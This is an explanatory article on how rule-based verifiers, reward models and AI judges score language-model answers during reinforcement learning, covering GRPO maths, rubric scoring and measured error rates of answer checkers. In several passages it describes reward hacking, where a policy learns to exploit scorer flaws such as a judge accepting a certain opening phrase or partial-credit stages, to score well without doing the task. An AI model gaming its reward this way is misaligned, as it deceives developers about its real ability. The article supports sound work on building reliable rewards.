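# Rule-based verifiers and learned reward models as reward signals for reinforcement learning of language models

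## How a reward trains a language model, and what can supply it

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers use the method late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and usually after it has imitated worked examples. The reward can come from a program that applies a fixed rule, such as comparing the final number in a solution with an answer key, or from a second language model whose output serves as a grade.

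Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* and each answer it samples during training a *rollout*. A *scorer* is anything that assigns a reward to a rollout. A scorer that is itself a language model is a *trained evaluator*, a term that covers several quite different designs.

### One training step

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, divides a training step into six stages. The training software draws a batch of prompts. The policy writes a group of complete answers to each prompt, often eight or sixteen, while the software records the probability the policy gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) it produced. The scorer grades each answer. The software then converts the grades into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse each answer did than the others in its group. A loss function weights each token by its answer's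 advantage, and a gradient step on that loss updates the policy, which then answers the next batch of prompts. In Verma's runs, where the scorers are mostly programs that need little compute, writing the answers takes most of the time.

The comparison between siblings comes from one particular algorithm. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as a lighter form of the older proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains an extra network to predict how much reward to expect, and measures each answer against that prediction. GRPO drops the extra network, with a large saving in memory, and measures each answer against the average of its own group. If a prompt has $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

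$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation.

Suppose the policy answers one maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, and the scorer gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each right answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the two right answers and lowers that of every token in the six wrong ones. The same sum for other counts gives this:

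| Right answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the top and bottom rows, all eight answers earn the same reward, so each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. (The formula then divides zero by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves more generally that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one prompt is the standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average gradient direction of the right answers and that of the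 wrong ones. So the third column of the table also gives the strength of the update, which is largest for an even split and zero when all the answers are right or all are wrong.

Unanimous groups, in which the answers are all right or all wrong, are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a problem that the policy solves one time in twenty, that is about 66% at a group size of eight. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems with measured solve rates, and calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. Even with a scorer that never makes a mistake, that share of the groups would have no effect on the policy. Of the two variants in their title, Dr. GRPO responds by leaving out the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO responds by discarding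 unanimous groups and sampling others.

A token's advantage determines whether training raises or lowers its probability, and two further terms limit the size of the change. The loss uses the ratio of the token's new probability to its recorded old one. The algorithm clips this ratio, typically to within about 20% of its starting value according to Verma, so that no single batch can move the policy very far. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, keeps the policy close to a reference copy of itself.

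DeepSeek-AI trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). That makes about 5.3 million answers to score. No team of people could grade them all, and even a small price or error rate per verdict adds up.

### What can supply the score

A *rule-based verifier* is a program with fixed logic. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, uses one for GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. It extracts the last number in the answer and compares it with the key. A match earns 10 and anything else earns 0. Other verifiers run code against tests or pass a formal proof to a proof checker such as Lean. A verifier needs something to check against, which a person or another system must supply beforehand, and it must be able to find the answer in the text. To make the answer easier to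 find, DeepSeek-AI asked for it in a fixed place, such as a box, and added a separate, equally weighted reward for following the required format.

A *scalar reward model* outputs a single number for an answer, and it gets its standard from comparisons. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out the usual model. If $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a labeller prefers $a$ is

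$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

and training adjusts the scores until the recorded preferences become as likely as possible. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding five points to every answer changes nothing. A score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself. GRPO suits such models for just this reason, as Shao and colleagues noted, since it only ever compares answers to the same prompt.

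DeepSeek-AI trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, using preferences from an earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than from people. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times with the order shuffled, to offset any bias towards the answer that came first. The developers kept only pairs with a clear margin, and they balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. The reward model had the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1, plus a layer that outputs the score.

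A *model-based verifier* is closer to the rule. It is a language model that receives the question, the policy's answer and a reference answer, and judges whether the two answers agree. For example, it can recognize that "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number even though they are different strings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a way to save computation by running TinyV, a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, only on answers the rule has rejected. TinyV can then recover correct answers written in unusual notation without rechecking the answers the rule accepted.

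A *judge* is a language model that grades without an answer key. It may compare two answers directly, or it may use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and mark each criterion met or not met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the reward by adding the absolute weights of the desirable criteria that the answer meets and the undesirable ones that it avoids, then dividing by the sum of all the absolute weights. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give a weight of 5 to advising an emergency call, 2 to asking how long the pain has lasted, and −3 to naming a drug dose. An answer that advises the call, doesn't ask about duration and names no dose scores (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8. An empty answer scores 0.3 because it avoids the undesirable criterion.

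With a graded reward like this one, the answers in a group all get the same score less often than with a right-or-wrong mark. According to Verma, partial credit in general has this effect because two wrong answers can get different scores, which gives the update a spread to use. Verma adds that a reward with a range of values also offers more ways to raise the score without improving the answer.

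### What it means for a scorer to be wrong

A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the scorer rewards. A *false negative* is a right answer that it rejects. If the scorer rejects one of the two right answers in the group of eight, the other has an advantage of +2.65. The rejected one has −0.38, the same as the wrong answers, so the update makes a correct solution less likely. If the scorer instead accepts both right answers and one wrong one, all three have an advantage of about +1.29, and the update reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right ones. The worst case is a group with no right answers. A perfect scorer would produce no update, but a single false positive gives a wrong answer an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight.

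The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the scorer accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. The *Youden index*, written $J$, combines them:

$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

A perfect scorer has $J = 1$. A scorer that accepts everything or flips a coin has $J = 0$. A checker that never accepts a wrong answer but rejects a tenth of the right ones has $J = 0.9$. If errors are random, the strength of the signal that the policy learns from is roughly proportional to $J$. But $J$ doesn't measure *which* wrong answers the scorer accepts, and that can matter more. An *exploitable error* is a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger, such as when a judge accepts any answer that opens with a certain phrase.

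These definitions assume that somebody knows what a right answer is. Gupta and Joshi point out that what counts as right is itself the designer's choice. If the designer wants sound reasoning and not just a correct final number, then a correct number reached through faulty steps is a false positive. For essays or medical advice, there may be no fact that settles which answer is right. Researchers then usually treat the verdicts of a stronger scorer, the *reference evaluator*, as the truth. They report the *agreement* of a scorer that takes less compute, which is how often it gives the same verdict as the reference evaluator on the same fixed answers. Any mistakes the reference evaluator makes affect that figure.

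### From human feedback to rules, and back to evaluators

Learned reward models were the first source of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Zeng and colleagues describe it, the language model first imitates demonstration answers. People then mark which of two answers they prefer, developers fit a reward model to those preferences so that it gives each answer a single score, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to raise that score. GRPO also started with a learned reward model. Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, with 64 answers per question, and raised its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

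*Tulu 3* named this alternative reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It kept the objective of human-feedback training but replaced the reward model with a verification function. The paper acknowledges that earlier work had already tried this on maths alone. *Tulu 3* trained with PPO on about 30,000 prompts, drawn from maths problems and checkable instructions. Its gains were modest. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%.

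The method spread after *DeepSeek-R1* appeared in January 2025. DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped the imitation stage and was trained only with rule-based rewards, and its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-AI said it did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had proved vulnerable to *reward hacking*, in which the policy finds ways to score well without doing the task, and because retraining them would have required a lot of computing.

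DeepSeek-AI still used learned reward models, though. The final DeepSeek-R1 had to write and converse as well as calculate, and no rule can score a conversation, so a later training stage added reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek-AI used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer risked reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, emphasizes this order and argues that the learned rewards were feasible only after rule-based training had made the model's reasoning solid.

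Rubrics then widened the range of tasks that trained evaluators could score. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a strong language model wrote criteria for each prompt, using reference answers in place of expert supervision, and a judge scored the rollouts against those criteria in an ordinary GRPO loop. This extended the method to areas where no program can check the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the rubric literature, reports that rubrics are also used where a rule can check the answer. For example, some criteria penalise spurious steps in a mathematical argument whose final answer a rule would accept.

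### The choice, and the evidence on it

A developer setting up a training run must decide whether a fixed rule is enough for the task and, if not, how large and accurate a trained evaluator needs to be. A rule takes almost no compute but can score only outputs it can parse. A large evaluator can score nearly any output, but it uses much more compute on every rollout and may have blind spots that the policy will learn to exploit. A small evaluator would avoid much of this tradeoff if it were accurate enough.

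Six kinds of evidence can inform the choice of scorer, and they differ in strength. The most plentiful are tests on fixed answers, in which researchers collect answers with known verdicts and count a scorer's mistakes. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but the policy changes during training and soon writes answers unlike those in the test. Theory predicts how a given error rate should affect learning, under simplifying assumptions about how errors are distributed. In planted-error experiments, researchers corrupt a correct scorer and watch the effect. This isolates the cause, though real scorers' errors are seldom so regular. Observed exploitation comes from training runs in which a policy found a flaw that nobody had planted in the scorer. Matched training runs change only the scorer, so they give the most direct evidence, but they are also the most expensive to produce. Measurements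 of computing cost cover memory, time and money.

The training evidence covers a narrow range of models and tasks. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes 46 studies that train a policy, and 44 of them use a model from the Qwen family. The policies rarely exceed 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

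## When a rule can score an answer and when a trained evaluator is needed

A fixed rule can score a task by itself if four conditions hold. First, informed people agree on the right answer (consensus). Second, a program can find the answer in the policy's output (extraction). Third, some procedure recognises every correct way of writing the answer (equivalence). Fourth, the program checks the property that the developer wants (validity).

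OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a service that lets customers train an OpenAI model with their own scorer, gives a practical test for consensus. Experts who work independently and see only the instructions and information the model sees should arrive at the same answer. The limit on information matters when, for example, a biopsy settles a diagnosis but the prompt gives only the patient's symptoms. Careful doctors who see only the prompt will disagree, and an answer key based on the biopsy rewards the policy for guessing.

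The effect on training depends on which condition fails. When extraction or equivalence fails, the rule mostly produces false negatives, because it rejects correct answers that appear in the wrong place or take an unexpected form. A model-based verifier can recover many of them. When validity fails, the rule produces false positives, and a stronger evaluator helps only if someone asks it to check the property the rule missed. Without consensus there is no answer key, so neither the rule nor the model-based verifier can be used, which leaves the judge and the scalar reward model.

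The table applies the conditions to nine tasks, roughly in order of how hard they are for a rule.

| Task | Weakest condition | Main fault of a plain rule | Scorer that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer contest answer | None | Rewards a rare lucky guess | Exact match |
| Symbolic expression | Equivalence | Rejects the same expression in another form | Computer algebra |
| Set of intervals | Extraction and equivalence | Rejects or misreads unfamiliar notation | Parser that knows the answer's type, then a model-based verifier for what it rejects |
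| Code with unit tests | Validity | Accepts code that fails on untested inputs | Tests, plus a watch for shortcuts |
| Formal proof | Validity | Accepts a proof of the wrong statement | Proof checker |
| Word limit | Validity | Accepts any text of the right length | Rule for the limit, trained evaluator for the rest |
| Free-text science answer with a key | Equivalence | Rejects paraphrases | Model-based verifier |
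| Medical advice | Consensus on the answer as a whole | Has no key to compare with | Judge with a rubric |
| Story | Consensus | Has no key to compare with | Scalar reward model, or a judge that compares two stories |

### Answers that have a key

The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can score a response by reading the number from a fixed place in it and comparing that number with the key. The only doubt is whether a correct answer reflects sound reasoning, since a policy can reach the right number by luck or through faulty working, though a blind guess is right only once in a thousand tries.

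A rule can score four-option multiple choice just as easily, but the reward is much worse because lucky guesses also earn it. If a policy that knows nothing guesses on all eight rollouts for a question, the chance that at least one guess is right is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. GRPO then reinforces whatever reasoning preceded the correct guess. OpenAI therefore advises customers to make tasks guess-proof, for instance by splitting broad classes into subclasses or turning the options into an open question.

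The same expression can be written in many ways. If the key is $(x+1)^2$, then $x^2+2x+1$ is also correct, but a string comparison rejects it. A computer algebra system instead subtracts one expression from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero. Microsoft AI (2026), in its report on the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, lists SymPy, an open-source algebra library, as one of its scorers. No algorithm can decide equality for every pair of expressions once they can contain functions such as sine and the absolute value, so the software will occasionally fail to simplify a difference that is zero and give a correct answer no reward. Evaluating both expressions at a few random points catches many of these cases.

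Sets of intervals are harder to check in practice because they are hard to parse, although the mathematics is easier. Once a program has parsed two finite unions of intervals, it can always decide whether they are the same set. But policies may write the same set as (−∞, −1] ∪ (2, 5), as "x ≤ −1 or 2 < x < 5", or with the intervals in the opposite order. The string "(2, 5)" can also mean a point in the plane, so the program needs the expected answer type in advance. Gupta and Joshi describe an arrangement that fits well here, in which a small model-based verifier rechecks only the answers that the rule rejects.

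A rule cannot reliably recognize equivalent free-text answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) gives the question "Is quantum physics deterministic?" with the key "No". The policy's sixteen rollouts agreed on the substance but used ten different wordings, such as "Quantum physics is not deterministic." A rule that looks for "No" rewards only the rollouts that used that bare word. Consensus and validity both hold, so a model-based verifier can still use the key.

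OpenAI's service includes scorers that measure word overlap with the key, but these suit tasks in which the wording itself matters, and here it doesn't. Suppose the key is "Quantum physics is not deterministic" and the policy wrongly answers "Quantum physics is deterministic". All four of the answer's words appear among the key's five, so precision is 1, recall is 0.8, and their usual combination (the F1 score) is 0.89. The correct answer "No" shares no word with the key and scores 0.

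### Code, proofs and length limits

Many different programs can solve the same task, and unit tests avoid the equivalence problem by checking what a program does, regardless of how it is written. But passing doesn't prove a program correct, because a test suite covers a limited number of inputs and the program can be wrong on others.

Building a trustworthy test suite takes a lot of work, as Microsoft AI's account of its software tasks illustrates. From public GitHub repositories, the company collected about 4.87 million merged changes that linked to a reported issue and came with their own tests. It ran each change's tests without the fix and again with it. Tests that went from failing to passing were used to judge whether a policy had solved the issue, and tests that passed both times were used to check that it hadn't broken something else. A further check confirmed over several trials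 that an empty change failed and the original developer's fix passed. Only 265,617 tasks, or 5.5%, passed all these steps. Many of the others were dropped because the surrounding software would not build.

Some of the remaining tasks still lacked consensus. Microsoft AI found problem statements as vague as "fix things". Only the hidden tests specified the expected behaviour, so a skilled programmer could not have known what to write. The company had an agent score each task for clarity and rewrite poor statements to match the tests without giving away the solution.

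A proof checker, the strictest kind of rule, accepts any valid proof in its formal language, however unusual, and rejects everything else. It does not check whether the statement proved is the one the developer meant. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The reliability of the reward therefore depends heavily on who writes the specification and how carefully.

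Partial credit can make even a proof checker's reward less reliable. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training with Dafny, a programming language whose verifier tries to prove that code meets its specification. A pass from the verifier is close to a guarantee, but the reward came in stages, so a rollout could earn some of it without a full proof. Average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581 at step 430, then slipped to 0.539 at the final checkpoint, when the reward on training samples was 0.752. Those averages could come from real proofs or from a habit of collecting the early-stage rewards, and the researchers later inspected the outputs for signs of that habit.

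A program can easily check a word limit once someone has decided whether titles count and how to count hyphenated compounds. But the word count doesn't measure whether a hundred-word summary is good. A sensible approach is to have a program check the length and a trained evaluator judge the rest.

### Advice and stories

Doctors agree on much of what a reply to a worried patient should include, though they differ on the single best reply. A rubric scores replies on the points they agree on, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls the resulting reward "semi-verifiable".

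The paper follows the scoring convention of HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. The score is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, with negative weights for undesirable criteria, divided by the total of the positive weights. The chest-pain rubric from earlier has weights of 5 for advising an emergency call, 2 for asking about duration and −3 for naming a drug dose. An answer that only advises the call scores 5/7, or 0.71. If it also names a dose, it scores 2/7, or 0.29. An empty answer scores 0.

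Under the formula given earlier, which also awards credit for avoiding undesirable criteria, the plain emergency answer scored 0.8 and the empty one 0.3. These scores are a rescaled and shifted version of the HealthBench scores, equal to (7 × HealthBench score + 3) / 10. Rescaling and shifting the rewards leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, so both conventions train the policy identically unless a developer cuts off negative scores at zero. The choice also matters when a developer adds the rubric score to another reward.

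Stories lack even that partial consensus, and so do many everyday requests. Zeng and colleagues use the example of a student who needs to reply to a professor about a late assignment. In their preference data, a polite apology with a new date ranks above advice to say that you were busy and that professors have to deal with it. Neither is the only possible answer, but most labellers would rank them the same way. A scalar reward model learns from such rankings, even when labellers disagree. If they split evenly over two stories, the model fits their choices best by giving both stories the same score. The model therefore learns an average of the labellers' tastes, which may not be what the developer wanted, so its validity is never certain for these tasks.

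OpenAI's advice is stricter. It told customers that if conscientious experts don't agree on the answers to a task, the task may be too ambiguous and may need revising. This advice covered every scorer in the service, including language models. It is reasonable for someone training a specialized model on a few hundred examples, but a developer of a general assistant can't follow it, because users will also ask for things like stories, where experts may not agree on what is best.

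### Rewards from the policy's own probabilities

A third family of rewards uses neither a rule nor a second model. It asks how likely the policy itself is to produce the reference answer. VeriFree, an early method of this type, scores a rollout by how probable the reference answer is after the rollout's reasoning. The method of Xiao and colleagues also takes account of the answer that the policy actually gave. Let $s_1, \dots, s_M$ be the reasoning parts of several rollouts to one question, $a$ an answer and $a^*$ the reference. The reward for $a$ is

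$$R(a) = \frac{\sum_{j} P(a \mid s_j)\, P(a^* \mid s_j)}{\sum_{j} P(a \mid s_j)}$$

which is the average probability of the reference answer, weighted towards the lines of reasoning that would also lead to $a$. Suppose one line of reasoning leads to "No" with probability 0.6 and to "It is not deterministic" with probability 0.2, while another leads to them with probabilities of only 0.01 and 0.001. The longer answer then earns (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.001 × 0.01)/0.201, or about 0.60, although it doesn't match the key. An answer of "Yes" with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.7 earns about 0.02. Near misses also earn credit, which is a mixed blessing. In one maths problem whose answer was 14, the policy's 14 earned 0.752, its 13 earned 0.313 and its 94 almost nothing. The authors count this as useful grading, but 13 is simply wrong, and in a group with no correct rollout it would receive the largest advantage.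 In their runs with a 4-billion-parameter model on non-mathematical questions, the method reached an average of 48.7% over six tests, against 47.6% for a rule and 47.7% for a model-based verifier, and took 67.4 hours, against 54.7 and 57.5. VeriFree reached 44.9%. Averaging the new reward with the rule gave 49.0%. These are small differences, and the method still needs a reference answer, so it does nothing for advice or stories.

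### What developers choose

DeepSeek-AI kept neural reward models out of the reasoning stage of DeepSeek-R1 because of reward hacking and the cost of retraining. Both problems arise over a long training run, so an evaluator's good results on a fixed test would not have answered either objection. Neither objection implies that a rule judges a given answer more accurately. DeepSeek-AI did accept preference rewards for conversation.

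In 2026, Microsoft AI trained on science, mathematics and competitive programming problems only if they had a reference answer or a test suite. It scored answers with the tests, an AI judge or a tool such as SymPy, so it did not rely on rules alone even for problems with reference answers. For tasks in which the model acts over many steps, such as repairing a repository or working with a database, it combined checks on the outcome with AI feedback on things that are harder to specify, such as whether the model had understood the request. It used both signals in the same stage of training.

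Long research reports need a similar mixture. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) weights a judge's rubric score at 0.5, format at 0.2, citation quality at 0.2 and search use at 0.1. The judge marks each criterion on a scale from 0 to 4. A well-formatted, well-cited report that used search could therefore receive half the reward even if the judge gave its content a zero.

OpenAI's service let customers choose between rules and a model as judge. OpenAI's *Graders* lists a string check, a text-similarity score, a language model that returns a number, and the customer's own Python code, which can run for up to two minutes without network access. Another type combines the scores from several graders with an arithmetic formula. OpenAI recommends using a language model as judge for rich, open-ended answers, "when code falls short", and testing it first on answers that human experts have already ranked.

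Some options of the string check are risky if chosen carelessly. One awards full marks to any output that contains the key, so the answer "yes in some cases, no in others" passes whether the key is "yes" or "no".

OpenAI's worked example uses two scorers for one answer. The policy fills in a security questionnaire with a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and an explanation. A string check scores the label, GPT-4o scores the explanation between 0 and 1 against a reference, and the reward is the average. A right label with an explanation scored 0 therefore gets a reward of 0.5, as does a wrong label with an explanation scored 1. The formula also allows multiplying the scores, which would give both answers a reward of 0. That seems closer to what a buyer of security software would want, but it makes the reward sparser early in training.

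Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a hosted version with much the same scorers, notes that language-model scorers are not deterministic, which is another reason, besides accuracy, to prefer code. If a judge gives two identical rollouts in a group 0.8 and 0.6, the update pushes the probability of that text both up and down. OpenAI likewise recommends checking that a judge's grades are stable before training on them.

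OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning may end sooner because it supports only o4-mini, which OpenAI plans to shut down on 23 October 2026. The separate platform where customers ran the same scorers as tests is due to close on 30 November. In May 2026 Microsoft still offered reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini and had GPT-5 in private preview.

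### Rewriting tasks so that a rule can score them

A developer who prefers rules can change the task instead of the scorer. Verma divides late training into three parts: supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste using a learned judge, and reinforcement learning uses a program as the scorer. His book covers only the last. OpenAI's advice to replace multiple-choice questions with open ones moves tasks toward that kind of training, and Microsoft AI converted tasks this way on a large scale. It processed millions of textbooks, papers, forum threads and competition archives into more than five million problems, dropped items with no checkable answer, and had language models rewrite multiple-choice and proof problems as questions with a definite answer. It ran the rewriting three times and dropped any item whose versions disagreed.

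The company also tested its answer keys. When its strongest model rarely solved a problem, a judge compared the model's most common answer with the official one, in random order and without knowing which was which. If the judge preferred the model's answer, the company dropped the problem. This removes faulty keys, but it must also remove some hard problems with correct keys, where the model's wrong answer was persuasive. Even when a rule-based checker such as SymPy scored the rollouts, the quality of its key depended partly on a trained evaluator.

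Xiao and colleagues object that reliance on rules confines training to narrow tasks with well-defined answers. Microsoft AI's data fit that description. Mathematics makes up 58.5% of the problems, physics 13.2% and chemistry 10.9%, while biology accounts for 1.9% and economics for 0.7%. The filter may not be the only cause, since the source documents may have leaned towards mathematics to begin with.

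Experiments by Xiao and colleagues bear on how much narrow training data limits a model. They trained two Qwen3 base models, once on 7,500 mathematics problems and once on 50,000 university-level questions from other subjects, and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many disciplines. Before this training, the smaller model scored 42.0% and the larger 51.9%.

| Model | Reward | After training on mathematics | After training on other subjects |
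|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | Rule | 62.5% | 62.3% |
| 4 billion parameters | Policy's own probabilities | 60.8% | 63.8% |
| 8 billion parameters | Rule | 65.8% | 66.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | Policy's own probabilities | 64.8% | 69.7% |

Training on mathematics alone, with a rule as the scorer, carried over well to the general exam, although some of that gain may come from base models learning to finish an answer in the expected format. The broader questions added almost nothing when a rule scored them, but added 3.0 and 4.9 points when the reward could recognise a correct answer in free wording. This suggests that wider training data help mainly when the scorer can handle varied wording, which is a better argument for trained evaluators than the narrowness of mathematics alone. The evidence is thin, however, because the two datasets differ in size and number of training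 passes, and a multiple-choice exam is a poor test of writing or advice. Microsoft AI observed a similar one-way transfer, in which adding science and mathematics problems improved its model's software and tool-use performance, but software and tool-use tasks left its science results unchanged.

Rewriting a task can also damage validity, and the damage does not appear in the reward curve. A third of Microsoft AI's problems began as proofs, which the company converted because it considered proofs hard to verify without a stronger AI judge. But if the original problem asked for a proof that a value is correct and the new one asks only for the value, a policy can get full marks by stating the value even if its argument is bad. A developer who wants sound arguments needs a proof checker if the mathematics can be formalized, and otherwise a judge that reads the proof.

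## How often rules and trained evaluators err on fixed sets of answers

To test a scorer on fixed answers, researchers first need people to mark each answer right or wrong. For *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote one response to each, averaging 4,553 tokens. Two annotators marked every response, and a third person reviewed the marks. About 45% of the responses were right. Agreement between annotators was 0.88 to 0.92, so the marks themselves are slightly uncertain.

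Most papers report precision and recall instead of the two error rates. Recall is the share of right answers that the scorer accepts, so the false-negative rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and it depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If a scorer accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, its precision is 95% when half the answers are right. When only one answer in twenty is right, as on a problem that the policy rarely solves, its precision is 49%, and just over half of its rewards go to wrong answers. High precision on a balanced test is therefore weak evidence of high precision on hard training problems.

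### How an answer matcher works

Suppose the key is 1/2 and the policy's solution ends with "x = 0.50" in a box. The matcher extracts the contents of the last box and removes "x =", stray spaces and formatting commands. It then parses the rest into a mathematical expression and compares it with the key, first as text, then as a number within some tolerance, then symbolically, by checking whether the difference simplifies to zero. Here the text comparison fails and the numerical one succeeds. If the matcher cannot find or parse the answer, the reward is usually zero.

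Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, give side-by-side examples for three matchers and for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model they used as a verifier. Two matchers come from verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning, and the third is Hugging Face's Math-Verify.

| Reference | Answer | verl, basic | verl, improved | Math-Verify | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 2x | The same formula in a box | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
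| Four pairs of numbers | The same pairs, each in its own box | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 10 to 14 and −2 to 2, listed | The same ten numbers in two boxes, lower range first | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| A long list of triples | Only part of the list | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

The first three answers are right, but at least one matcher rejects each of them because of boxes or ordering. The last is incomplete, and only o3 accepts it. In another of their examples, the key is the family of functions ax + b with a > 0. The answer gives the same family in other letters but omits the condition that the multiplier is positive, and both o3 and verl's improved matcher accept it.

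A matcher can fail in more ways on harder mathematics. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) studied problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. In one case, SymPy failed to match −4ni with −4in because the key had an upright i and the policy's answer had an italic one. In another, the key and the answer were the same infinite product, but the key used n as the index where the answer used m, and the key began with "The generating function is".

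### How often matchers reject right answers

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three popular matchers on answers by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers that each matcher accepted were correct, but recall was lower. Gupta and Joshi put average recall on mathematics at 0.86 to 0.93, which means the matchers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers. Recall fell as low as 0.78 on Skywork-OR1, a harder collection, and was only 0.35 to 0.58 on general-science questions. The paper concludes that matchers become less reliable as models improve, because the problems that only strong models can solve tend to have answers that are hard to check.

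*TinyV* (2025) investigated how common false negatives are in mathematical training. According to Gupta and Joshi, its audit of 226,000 rejected answers showed that 38.5%, or about 87,000, were correct but received no reward, mostly because the policy had used a different language, format or notation. Calculating the false-negative rate would also require the number of correct answers that the rule accepted. If that number were 300,000, for example, the rate would be 22%.

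Much of this error comes from how developers configure the checker. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested checkers on rewrites of answers that preserve the meaning by construction, so every rejection is a false negative and no human labels are needed. Over 307,420 verdicts, four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same inputs. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of pairs. In one default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures on inputs the checker was supposed to handle. These faults are easy to repair once noticed, so a developer should run the reference answers through the checker before training. The percentages don't predict how many rollouts a training run would lose, because the study didn't weight the rewrites by how often a policy produces them.

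The matcher's failures also cluster within groups of rollouts, with an intraclass correlation of 0.53 across groups of eight in another study that Gupta and Joshi cite. A correlation of 0 would mean that failures were independent, and 1 that the matcher failed on all eight rollouts or none. Shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation, but a policy that writes its answer to a given question in much the same form each time would also produce it. A group in which the matcher rejects every right answer adds nothing to the update.

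### When rules accept wrong answers

Matchers produce false positives in these tests, but rarely. Xin's audit includes a checker that accepts any answer off by one when the key is 10,000 or more, presumably because it allows a relative error of one part in ten thousand. This fault can't affect AIME problems, whose answers never exceed 999, but it can affect counting problems with large answers.

Aggarwal and colleagues collected answers on which Math-Verify and o3 disagreed, and sampled 100 that only Math-Verify accepted and 100 that only o3 accepted. Eight annotators judged them, two to each answer, and the researchers kept the 168 on which both gave the same verdict. o3 was right on 94.05% of these and Math-Verify on the remaining 5.95%, since the two always disagreed. The published precision and recall imply that Math-Verify accepted 93 of the 168 answers, and that the annotators found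 only five of those equivalent to the answer key.

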